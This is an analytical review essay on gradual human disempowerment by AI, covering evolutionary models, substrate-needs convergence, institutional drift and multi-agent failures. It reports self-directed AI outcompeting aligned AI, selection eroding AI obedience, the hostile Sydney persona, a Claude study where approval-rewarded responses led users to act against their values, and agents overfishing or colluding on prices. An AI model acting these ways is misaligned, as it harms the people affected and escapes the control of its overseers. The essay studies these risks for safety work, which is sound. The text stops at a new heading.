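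People may also stop targeting their help at AI systems that have behaved well, because checking which ones have takes time and money, while the benefits of better AI may go to everyone, including neighbours who never check. In the model, checking slows the population growth of those who do it. If everyone shares the benefits equally, people who check gradually die out, and alignment disappears with them. If they keep some of the benefits for themselves, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it, because a few people have too little influence on which AI systems multiply.

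This is the least realistic part of the model. It treats careful checking as an inherited trait that spreads through births, although people can learn it from one another or hire inspectors. A state could also fund inspections through taxes, so that free riders pay too, and the peaceful baseline allows this. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that human responses may depend on institutions and collective decisions that their model leaves out.

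The speed of the change is uncertain. Suppose people no longer control which AI systems get copied, but restore all kinds equally. If helping reduces a system's relative growth by 5% per AI cycle and a human generation spans 50 cycles, the number of fully aligned instances relative to self-directed ones falls by about 92% in one human generation. But in simulations where people kept targeting their help, the average aligned share was still at least 87% after one human generation. It typically took 12 to 45 human generations, or at least 300 years, to get close to its long-run level of between 20% and 48%. Good behaviour in the first decades after controls end would therefore be weak evidence about the long run.

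### Whether alignment is enough for humans to survive

Selection may favour some help for people but too little to keep them alive. Lo and Zhao describe human population growth with the equation

growth = g + E × [f × b − (1 − f) × d]

The human population would grow at rate g without AI. E measures how strongly AI affects people, and it rises with the ratio of AI to people. The benefit of aligned activity is b, and the damage from self-directed activity is d.

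If AI's influence can grow without limit and aligned activity does as much good as self-directed activity does harm, people need at least half of AI activity to be aligned. If aligned activity does twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm, they need at least a third. With rare shocks and a 10% penalty for helping, the highest aligned share was 20%, even with perfect targeting. That is below both thresholds, so humans would not survive even though some AI activity would remain aligned.

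Two corollaries apply this result to the ways in which alignment can disappear. In the first, a growing AI population dilutes human help, and in the second, free riding ends targeting because everyone shares the benefits equally. In both, the human population falls towards zero with probability one, as long as two further conditions hold:

- a fully self-directed AI population would eventually make human growth negative
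- AI can grow faster without human help than humans would grow without AI

If AI depends entirely on people to recover from shocks, and people can help less as their numbers fall, each shock destroys more of the AI population as people die out. AI's harmful influence then weakens, and the human population can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that human numbers cannot fall to zero in this case if AI's influence is also limited. Butler's hope that dependence would protect people is therefore partly right, since complete dependence prevents extinction in the model even when it does not make AI very helpful.

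Between these cases, the outcome depends partly on luck. In one set of 1,000 simulations, AI could repair itself, but people became better at restoring it as their numbers grew, so helping people became more valuable. Human growth raised alignment to the necessary level within ten human generations in 52% of the runs. Early failures helped people by slowing the growth of AI while the human population was still increasing.

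However, Lo and Zhao's model assumes its most important step, that self-directed activity harms people, rather than deriving it from an account of food, land or wages. If the harm d were zero, the human population would keep growing even if no AI were aligned. The bookkeeping service that spends its profits on finding clients harms nobody directly, unless its data centres use so much land or electricity that people can no longer afford their own. Critch and Tsimerman's story of solar panels replacing farmland describes one way such harm could arise. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions because most of the quantities are difficult to estimate.

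The peaceful baseline also removes much of the danger because a shrinking human population could order AI systems to stop multiplying. The extinction results assume that AI multiplies without needing human permission. Under the baseline, the corollaries would hold only if people watched their own decline for generations without giving that order. That could happen if AI systems also grew people's food, or if no country would limit its copies before the others did, but the model includes neither possibility.

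### A model built to be stable

Somyajit Chakraborty's *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* reaches a more hopeful conclusion from very different assumptions. Chakraborty represents society as a network of people and AI agents in which each side supplies things the other needs. For example, AI provides prediction and memory, and people provide energy, maintenance and data. Every agent has a level of physical security, psychological trust and social acceptance, and AI agents also have a level of development. A single score for the whole society combines safety, mutual benefit, AI development and the ability to reverse decisions, minus conflict.

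Chakraborty then assumes that society always changes in the direction that raises this score fastest, so the score can't fall. Chakraborty proves that society will reach the same highest-scoring state from any starting point if the forces that restrain growth are stronger than the mutual benefits that reinforce it. The restraints are natural limits on each agent, penalties for conflict, and governance that discourages irreversible changes. Mutual benefit raises the level at which society settles, but it also makes this condition for stability harder to meet. If each side's growth feeds the other's and nothing slows them down, both can grow without limit.

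Chakraborty also simulated a smaller version with four quantities: human wellbeing, AI development, governance and conflict. With the standard settings, the simulated society settled into coexistence with little conflict and no AI domination. The starting level of AI development mattered most. Low or moderate levels led to coexistence for most starting levels of governance, but high levels led to AI domination. This would support strengthening governance before AI becomes very advanced, although the simulation illustrates the theory without using measurements of any real society.

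The shared score explains much of the difference from Lo and Zhao. A company in their model can gain by letting others pay for helping people, and nothing makes it consider the effect on society as a whole. In Chakraborty's model, no agent can gain at the expense of the shared score. The stability result thus shows what would happen if institutions had already aligned everyone's interests. Lo and Zhao's model of free riding addresses whether such institutions would survive competition.

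### The substrate argument

Some writers believe that selection would prevent a superintelligent AI from protecting people even if it sincerely wanted to. They call this theory substrate-needs convergence because it is based on the different physical needs of machines and living things. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a forum post by a writer called Will, summarises the theory without endorsing it.

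In this argument, a superintelligent AI is a large population of components that learn, and that repair and replace one another. No system can foresee all the effects of such changes, so some components will promote their own growth more than the AI intended. These components spread and gradually displace those that served the original goals. Machines and living things need different conditions. Making silicon chips, for instance, involves temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. Machines would also outcompete living things, so the AI would gradually make the Earth uninhabitable without intending to.

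Most readers who discussed the post thought the argument depended on its fifth premise, which is that an AI would need more control than any system could ever have to preserve its original goals against selection. The post aims only to make this premise plausible and leaves the proof to others. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, one of the theory's proponents replied that the argument took a long time to convey and offered another summary.

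The main defence of the premise is that an AI may be unable to predict the world well. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following every atom, because the atoms' movements average out. They can't do the same for three bodies orbiting one another, because small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, an AI's model of it will soon go wrong. Adding intelligence may not help, because it means adding components, which can interact in many more ways. The post also compares growth-seeking components to cancer. The immune system destroys most cells that turn cancerous, but one that escapes can kill the body.

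A commenter defending the theory cited Boeing. After the loss of two aircraft, the company had more reason than ever to check its work, but a door still came off one of its planes in flight. The commenter suggested that small lapses on a factory floor can combine in ways that no inspector anticipated.

Sceptics answered that small errors do not have to accumulate. Engineers keep failure rates low in very complicated systems by using backups and running equipment well below its limits, and a superintelligent AI should be better at this. Another reader suspected that the proof relied on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. On any timescale that matters, this reader said, the argument works only if the superintelligence is incompetent and spends too little effort monitoring itself. Will replied that the original arguments do not assume infinite time, and that extra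 effort would not help if the task was impossible.

The premise is hard to defend partly because it covers every possible system. Control also does not always require prediction. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by measuring and correcting the temperature, without forecasting the weather. An AI might likewise keep the air breathable without knowing which of its components would threaten the air supply, as long as it detected the change in time and could reverse it.

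Backups raise a more difficult problem. Suppose an AI produces a million growth-seeking variants over its lifetime and has three safeguards, each of which misses one variant in a thousand. If the safeguards fail independently, each variant has a one in a billion chance of getting past all three, so the chance that any of the million escapes is about one in a thousand. But if the safeguards share the same blind spot, about a thousand variants will escape. The theory's proponents accept that backups work well in aircraft, where the software does not keep changing, but doubt that they would work for an economy of machines that keep rewriting themselves. That doubt is reasonable, but it supports a claim about risk, not the fifth premise's claim of impossibility.

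Another reader objected with an analogy. A villager bitten by a werewolf learns that he will kill everyone he loves at the next full moon. If he cares about them, he will kill himself first. The reader argued that an AI that cared about people and understood the theory would likewise shut itself down. A defender of the theory replied that the AI might have other goals that give it a reason to continue. That is possible, but then the harm would result from the AI's original values, and the theory was supposed to apply even when those values were good.

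Substrate-needs convergence is hard to reconcile with the peaceful baseline, even though it requires no hostile intent: machines could poison the air merely as a side effect of making chips. People would presumably order the machines to stop long before the air became unbreathable, and under the baseline the machines would obey. The theory's conclusion follows only if selection also removes this obedience, in which case the theory is a prediction that the peace would not last.

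### Can good values compete?

Even if humans survive, competition could wear away what they care about. Joe Carlsmith examined this possibility in a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (Carlsmith, 2025). That month's post-AGI workshop included a shorter version, according to Schaeffer's notes.

Carlsmith first separates human labour from human values. He thinks people will in the long run be unable to compete with machines at almost any kind of work. But parents who aren't good at fighting can still protect their children by hiring a security guard, whose labour is directed by the parents' values. AI could work for humanity in the same way, which would let human values compete even if human workers could not.

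He then separates two ways competition could still go wrong. In the first, everyone ends up worse off. For example, two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, but neither dares to disarm alone. Since everyone involved wants to avoid this outcome, they have a reason to make an agreement, and better technology may make it easier to enforce. Free riding in Lo and Zhao's model can be a problem of this kind, since people could all be better off if everyone paid towards the inspections.

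In the second, one side loses because of what it values. Christiano suggested that good agents could avoid this by copying whatever strategy works for their rivals, an idea known as the strategy-stealing assumption. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy beings can gather resources in the same way as a machine that wants to fill it with paperclips. They need to differ only at the end, when they decide how to use the resources.

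Carlsmith thinks this assumption may fail against what he calls locust-like values, which aim only at growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else, even for paperclips, would refuse and could fall behind. An agreement to slow down would not work, because slowing down would give the locust nothing it wants.

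He also lists less extreme disadvantages of good values:

- people with moral principles may refuse to lie, cheat or steal
- they have to protect fragile human bodies
- they spend resources on making sure that their successors share their values
- they stop to consider whether what they are doing is right

Under the peaceful baseline, AI systems do not use force or lie to gain power. This removes part of the first disadvantage, but the other three remain. A company that never considers the consequences of its plans can expand faster than a careful rival without breaking any promise. Lo and Zhao's self-directed instances have a similar advantage over aligned ones in every normal cycle, although nothing in the model requires them to value growth or anything else.

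It is also uncertain how bad a world of locusts would be. To keep winning, they would have to remain highly intelligent and inventive. If any mind capable of reflecting on itself is conscious, their world might contain a great deal of conscious experience, and perhaps even variety and beauty. Carlsmith does not rely on this possibility. He thinks people should not simply let competition run its course, because such a world could plausibly be very bad.

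The size of the locusts' advantage depends on facts nobody knows yet, such as whether a settled galaxy would be easy to defend. If so, arriving a little later would matter less, because the locusts could not take galaxies that others had already settled. In an ordinary economy, the advantage depends on how quickly the winners can grow. The second bookkeeping service needed 20 years to reach almost 90% of the market, which would give a government time to notice the change and pay for the lessons.

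Carlsmith's remedy for locust-like values is to restrict competition. People could ban the creation of agents with such values, or limit how fast agents reproduce, settle space or build up military power. The peaceful baseline allows such limits, but they would give someone the power to decide which values may spread. Carlsmith warns that this could end in totalitarian rule, or in a world where nobody can experiment or change their mind. He compares such control to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

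## Working out government, culture and delegation when AI does as it is told

Banning locust-like agents or limiting how fast AI systems multiply would require a government that acts for its people. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep acting for their people. They think states, markets and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because none of them can run without people. If AI takes over people's work, these institutions could drift away from what people want, even if every AI system does exactly as it is told.

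The argument assumes gradual progress in AI and no coordinated power-seeking by AI systems. These assumptions are looser than the peaceful baseline because they allow a government to use AI-controlled police against protesters. To isolate the risk that remains under the peaceful baseline, an analyst therefore has to exclude the mechanisms that need force or deception.

### Being needed

People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. They also influence institutions without trying, because institutions need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, and so have to keep those people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence may matter more, though people rarely notice it because they have never lived without it.

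Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and spending. If it neglects public health and a tenth of these taxpayers become too ill to work or spend, it loses about $8 billion, or 8% of its revenue. Thirty years later, it collects $400 billion, $5 billion from people and the rest from AI firms. The same neglect now costs it about $0.5 billion, or 0.125% of its revenue. People can still vote, but the government has lost a strong financial reason to pay for clinics.

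Duvenaud said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He claimed that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last 200 or 300 years because the states needed them.

Pensioners are a difficulty for this claim, since rich democracies spend a great deal on them even though most will never work again. A defender could answer that today's workers expect to become pensioners and vote accordingly. Even so, pensions show that votes can protect people who produce nothing, at least in countries where many other voters still work.

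### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers receive about 60% of national income, according to the figures Kulveit and colleagues use. What companies make therefore depends largely on what workers want to buy. If wages fall towards the cost of computing, this link weakens even as output grows, and companies may make more of what AI firms order, such as chips and power plants.

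Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. People are relatively disempowered if they stay rich, through shares or state payments, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. They are absolutely disempowered if they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI firms outbid them for land and energy.

Even the absolute kind could come about through ordinary law. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that property taxes already push some older people out of houses larger than they need. Suppose a family owns an acre worth $50,000 and pays a 1% annual property tax, or $500. If demand from data centres raises the land's value to $50 million, the tax rises to $500,000 and the family may have to sell. It would receive $50 million from the sale, so it would be in trouble only if land had become just as expensive everywhere else. Duvenaud expects a long and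 comfortable period before anything so basic runs short.

People may hand over decisions much earlier. A company that checks every investment by hand will be slower than a rival that lets AI invest, and may go out of business. Duvenaud thinks relying on people will come to look irresponsible. Putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation, in his view, would seem like letting a child do it.

People may also stop learning skills before machines have mastered them, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects software to read medical scans by the time she qualifies has little reason to spend ten years learning to read them. If enough students think this way, hospitals run short of radiologists and need the software sooner.

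### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas, practices and stories that compete to spread. Until now, all of these have needed human hosts. A useful recipe spreads because it helps the people who cook it, while a belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, as he tells it, believed in no violence and no sex. (A crusade also had a good deal to do with their disappearance.)

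AI can create and pass on culture too, so an idea might spread without doing its human followers any good. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and later models were trained on this text. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. They see Sydney as an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily. But Sydney also spread in large part because people found it entertaining. AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent such behaviour, so the episode is also an example of successful correction.

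Speed may be harder to deal with. People took decades to learn to recognise spam and addictive social media feeds. AI could try out thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory or an advertisement and keep the most effective ones, which would leave people less time to learn to resist them.

This doesn't require anyone to lie. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that many viewers regret the time they spend on short, attention-grabbing videos, and that their makers know this. A maker who switches to long educational programmes loses viewers. Giving each maker an obedient AI would not help, because the market would still reward short videos.

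Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who can make more elaborate art than before and share it more widely but have little influence over the states they live in. Conquest did much to put them in that position, so the comparison illustrates a possible outcome but not a peaceful route to it.

The argument about culture is also harder to test than the one about wages, because culture shapes what people want and therefore how satisfied they say they are.

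### The state

States have depended on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence made states more inclusive and responsive. They also mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in public education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later.

Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a clerk can refuse to apply a cruel rule. An AI system with perfect intent alignment would refuse only if its operator wanted it to. In these roles, obedience increases the danger because it removes a check that disobedient humans used to provide.

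Elected politicians may also lose control over policy. Duvenaud predicted that they would gradually come to relay what their AI advisers told them. At first this might improve government, as good human advisers do. Candidates would promise to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, but once elected they would find no workable way to slow automation. Voters would then elect someone who made the same promises more forcefully.

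The table shows which of these mechanisms are compatible with the peaceful baseline.

| Mechanism | Compatible with the baseline? |
|---|---|
| Tax revenue comes from AI firms instead of citizens | Yes |
| AI firms lobby against limits on AI | Yes, if they do not deceive anyone to gain power |
| Laws become too complex for people to follow | Yes |
| Media exploit psychological weaknesses for profit | Yes, since the motive is money |
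| Obedient machines replace soldiers who could refuse orders | Yes, but the state may not use the machines against people |
| AI-controlled police crush protests | No |

The baseline therefore rules out the most frightening part of the argument about states, in which a government uses AI to suppress revolt. The government has fewer reasons to listen to its citizens but still has to face elections.

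### When one repair weakens another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between economy, culture and state carry harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. Citizens who lose economic power might use the state to regain it, and citizens who distrust the state might rely on a free press. But the tobacco industry used its profits for decades to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

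Solving one problem can also create another. Suppose the state taxes AI firms and pays every citizen a basic income. This solves the problem of lost wages, but citizens who used to support the state now depend on it. A government that wanted to cut the payments would have more power over them than any employer had. Giving voters more direct control might protect them, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to AI-made media that sways voters.

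Duvenaud thinks such payments could also turn citizens against one another. In the part of the interview that Wilbin summarised, he compared people living on a fixed pool of payments to baby birds in a nest, where food for one means less for the rest. If 30% or 40% of people had no job and nothing to do but campaign for a larger share, he said, the state could not tolerate the protests it allows today and would restrict them. He conceded that the pool need not be fixed, because people could campaign together for a larger one.

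Dependence between institutions can greatly raise the risk that they all fail. Suppose the economy, culture and the state each have a 30% chance of ceasing to serve people. If these failures are independent, the chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But if the first failure raises the chance of the second to 80%, and the first two raise the chance of the third to 80%, the chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 19%.

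Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think the failures are connected but don't estimate how strongly. The connections can also work in people's favour. Voters who still control the state can tax AI firms, and households with money can pay for newspapers that watch the state.

### Countries that live on oil

Some governments already need little from their citizens. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it lives mainly on outside income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as evidence that a government becomes more independent of its citizens when it does not need their taxes. Such a government can leave people untaxed, which gives them less reason to take part in politics, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

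Research on oil and democracy gives this analogy some support. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for income and several other differences. It found some evidence for three explanations. Low taxes and generous spending may weaken the demand for democracy, oil money may pay for stronger security forces, and oil wealth may fail to move people into the education and jobs that often precede democracy.

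In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding that oil makes countries less democratic. Many oil states were autocracies before anyone found oil there, so a difference between countries with and without oil may have a cause older than oil production. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make a country less democratic.

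Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) then re-examined this evidence in *The Big Oil Change* and argued that oil began to obstruct democracy only around 1980, after governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies and could keep much more of the money. The dispute is not settled, but overall the evidence that oil helps autocracies survive is stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in the late 1960s and has remained one.

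For AI, this suggests that a country's existing political system matters a great deal. If the first countries to live on AI revenue are old democracies, Norway may be a better guide than Saudi Arabia. It also matters who receives the money. If private firms own the AI, the state depends on those firms, so it does not become independent of everybody.

The analogy could also make AI look safer than it is. Even the richest oil state needs people to staff its ministries and police stations, whereas a state with sufficiently capable AI might not. No country has been in that position, so we cannot infer what would happen from the history of oil.

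### Loyal advisers

If AI does as it is told, people can tell it to look after their interests. A citizen could ask her AI adviser whether a new law will weaken her vote, which party would repeal it and how to organise a campaign. Millions of people with such advisers should notice any gradual loss of their influence and correct it. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this was "the biggest reason for hope".

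He gave two reasons why it might not be enough. First, people may all see a disaster coming and still be unable to agree on how to prevent it. Before the First World War, many people saw the danger, and their efforts to protect themselves added to it. Second, governments may keep the most loyal AI for themselves. Nearly everyone agrees that AI should refuse to help terrorists build bombs, but a government could also forbid it to help organise an effective protest, leaving citizens with advisers that could not help them against the state.

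The peaceful baseline allows for such restrictions, because a government can impose them by law. But voters would have to accept them, and an honest adviser could at least tell voters what it was not allowed to do.

Critics also doubt that nobody would end up in charge, because obedient AI follows someone's orders. If AI firms make enormous profits and follow their shareholders' instructions, the shareholders become very powerful. If AI runs the ministries, whoever directs the AI gains power. On this view, power is more likely to become concentrated among a few people. For humanity to lose control altogether, the shareholders and officials would have to lose it too, and it is hard to see how that would happen while the AI still follows their orders. A politician could also presumably win an election by promising to stop building data centres and feed people instead.

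Most people would be disempowered either way, so even if this objection is right, the future would not be much safer for them. But they should respond to the danger differently. Wider ownership, competition law and limits on political donations would help against a small group of owners, but would do much less against an economy that no human controls.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud replied that owners can lose power without a fight. English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution held the land and the political connections, and many knew the new entrepreneurs personally, but they missed out on most of the new wealth. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. He compared the future owners of a machine economy to a head of state who no longer understands the country. He also thought AI systems might eventually win legal rights and own property. However, he admitted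 he had no decisive argument that humans would fail to keep a small share of the income forever.

The historical examples fit the peaceful baseline only loosely, because the entrepreneurs who overtook the aristocrats worked for themselves, while AI firms under intent alignment work for their owners. Even an owner who doesn't understand her company can stop it from expanding by ordering it to stop.

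Competition is a stronger reason to expect her not to give that order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that anyone who limits AI gives something up, and that rivals without limits gain at their expense. Suppose one country requires human approval for all important decisions and its economy grows by 5% a year, while its neighbour has no such rule and grows by 8%. After 25 years, the first economy is about 3.4 times its original size and the second about 6.8 times, which makes the country whose people have less control the more powerful one.

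How much this matters depends on what the larger country can do to the smaller one. In the real world, a government may drop the rule because it fears invasion. Under the peaceful baseline, the careful country mainly risks losing investors and being outbid for oil or metals. Small countries live beside much larger economies today without copying all their laws. Assuming peace reduces the competitive pressure on companies less than the pressure on countries, because a company that falls far enough behind its rivals still goes bankrupt.

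Countries could also agree on common limits. Duvenaud expects AI to make such agreements easier, but he fears that people may lose their influence first. In that case, the machines would later coordinate among themselves.

### What Duvenaud's estimate covers

When Duvenaud was asked in August 2025 how he divided the probability of doom between sudden and gradual disempowerment, he gave only a total, 70% to 80%. He told 80,000 Hours that he would count it as doom if, by 2100, he could see that almost everything he valued had been destroyed. This would not require people to be dead. For example, someone might have forced them to become poor digital copies of themselves that nobody ever runs.

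The estimate covers every route to that outcome, including AI takeovers and human coups. He thought the most likely future was gradual disempowerment followed by a faster loss of control, perhaps because alignment fails after all. He gave no separate estimate for peaceful futures in the interview.

His estimate also depends heavily on what he values. He expects competition to replace humans with something that cares only about growth. When his interviewer asked him to suppose that a future full of competing, intelligent beings was good in itself, he lowered his estimate to 5% or 10%, to cover the chance that a single lasting power would impose the wrong values on everyone. Most of the original figure therefore comes from a judgement about which futures would be worth having. He said he had only recently begun to think about whether competition would win in the long run, and that nobody should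 take his answer to that question very seriously.

### Why aligned parts may not add up

The third argument in Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* reaches a conclusion similar to that of Kulveit and colleagues, without relying on the claim that institutions need people. Großmann writes, "Alignment does not compose." Even if each AI system meets whatever standard of alignment we have agreed on, a group of them may not behave well, and a group that does behave well may still produce a bad result once it interacts with human institutions and their incentives.

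Suppose a million people use AI tax advisers that serve each client perfectly. The advisers find a lawful way for each client to pay $2,000 less, and all of them are pleased. The government loses $2 billion in revenue and closes schools that most of those clients wanted to keep. No adviser has disobeyed or deceived anyone, and testing one more thoroughly would not have revealed a fault.

Großmann supports the argument partly with experiments on groups of AI agents, but acknowledges that the experiments use different definitions of alignment and that none shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The bad results could therefore have come from flaws in the agents rather than from combining them.

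One opposing view is that AI is a normal technology whose effects always pass through people and institutions, so a parliament could close the tax loophole within a year. Großmann agrees that institutions matter but replies that they also change in response to AI. The argument here needs something like the account of Kulveit and colleagues, because a parliament would close the loophole only if it still wanted the schools open.

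Another response is to build AI that avoids side effects, for example by keeping future options available. Großmann accepts that this can work in controlled settings but thinks it would be much harder in an open society. It might still help the schools, because an adviser concerned for humanity as a whole, and not just for its client, could warn people about the shortfall before they all used the loophole.

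The claim that alignment is insufficient is also fairly modest. Good brakes are not enough to ensure road safety, but most journeys still end safely. Similarly, the argument shows that a world of aligned AI could go wrong, but not how often it would.

### Evidence that people hand over judgement

All of this assumes that people will let AI decide things for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their co-authors, Duvenaud and Douglas, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

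The team counted a person as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about reality were inaccurate, their value judgements did not reflect their own values, or their actions went against those values. The team could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so it mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated that potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

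| What the team measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% for each |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually taken actions against their values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

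These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential was concentrated in personal matters, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

In some of the conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner. Claude supplied complete messages, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them, and the users appeared to send them with few or no changes. Some people later regretted messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

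Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training AI to earn approval may therefore encourage behaviour that could disempower users, much as selection favours whatever customers reward. The share of rated conversations with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the team could not tell why. Different people may have been giving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more.

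The stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but one level on the four-level scale is the difference between moderate and severe. The true number of harmed users could also be higher than the table shows, since someone who regrets following advice may never come back to say so.

This is evidence that some people willingly hand over personal decisions to AI, but it is only weak evidence about collective control. A man who lets Claude write his love letters can still vote, change jobs or stop using Claude. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and widespread than what they measured. They suggest that the two could be connected if people working with AI outcompete people working alone, and if their joint work reflects human values less well.

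Losing a skill is different from losing judgement. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who has satellite navigation and forgets how to navigate by the stars is no less able to live by their values. Losing a skill matters more when people need it to check the machine or to manage without the machine.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of such a loss among doctors, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced AI that points out possible growths on the screen. The team took colonoscopies that doctors did without AI and compared those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

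Before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a lack of training is unlikely to explain the drop. However, the comparison was not randomized, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is too short to show whether the loss would last.

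Even if AI caused the whole drop, the hospitals did not lose control of anything. They could schedule regular practice without AI, or stop using AI. A loss of skill would threaten collective control if it spread so far that switching off the AI would kill patients.

Evidence about collective control would have to come from institutions instead of individuals. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the complexity of new laws and how far democratic procedures still affect outcomes. A government could also test this directly by switching off the AI in one pensions office for a week and counting how many pensions the staff paid on time.

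## Testing for harm among well-behaved agents

Researchers can put a few AI agents in charge of a small shared resource, repeat the experiment dozens of times and change one rule at a time. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal instead of just answering a question. Many of these experiments use an imaginary lake. Researchers can't run the same kind of test on a whole country to see whether obedient AI tax advisers would lead to school closures.

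### Five agents and a lake

The lake holds 100 tons of fish. Five agents fish it every month, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, the remaining 50 double back to 100, and the fishing can go on forever. The table shows what happens if each tries to take 12.

| Month | Stock at the start | Total catch | Left in the lake | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
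| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The fish run out in the third month, when each agent has caught 32 tons in total. At 10 tons a month, each would have caught 120 tons in a year.

A single agent can cause the same collapse more slowly. If one takes 12 tons a month while the others stay at 10, and nobody adjusts, the stock collapses in the fifth month. The agent has a reason to overfish. Taking two extra tons now leaves four fewer tons of fish next month, and if all five share that loss equally, each loses 0.8 tons. The agent that overfished is still 1.2 tons ahead, while the other four lose 3.2 tons between them.

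Overfishing is easier to correct early. If all five agents notice the problem in the second month and take 6 tons each, the lake refills completely. If they wait until the third month, they have to stop fishing for a month and then take only 6 tons each the next month. None of this requires an agent to disobey its owner, since an owner who asks for a good catch gets one for two months.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

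*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

| Failure | The agents' goals | Do people want them to cooperate? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | Two cars block an ambulance because they pull over to different sides |
| Conflict | Different, but all could gain by cooperating | Yes | Five agents empty a lake |
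| Collusion | Usually different | No | Two shops keep their prices high |

"Conflict" here covers any case, with or without fighting, in which agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have made some of them better off and none worse off. Five agents that empty a lake while remaining polite to each other are in conflict by this definition, even though they meet every condition of the peaceful baseline.

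Restaurant tables are a shared resource, though a less obvious one than fish. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If a thousand assistants did this, every restaurant would be fully booked but half empty.

Speed can make such failures worse. In another of their examples, assistants that constantly switch their users to better deals could destabilise banks. Suppose a bank keeps a tenth of its deposits in cash, and assistants acting for 5% of its customers move their savings to a rival that pays more interest. Other assistants notice that money is leaving and move their users' savings before the cash runs out. Human customers might take days to do this, which would give the bank time to borrow, but the assistants might take minutes. The bank could then fail even though each assistant acted sensibly for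 its user.

Collusion usually means secret cooperation at someone else's expense. The peaceful baseline allows secret price-fixing unless the analyst also assumes that AI systems obey the law. Sellers can also collude tacitly, when each learns that high prices are profitable, and existing law may not cover AI systems that do this.

The remedy depends on the type of failure, because letting agents talk helps them coordinate but may also help them collude. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another, but they warn that greater ability could make conflict and collusion worse.

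### Agents that are too different or too similar

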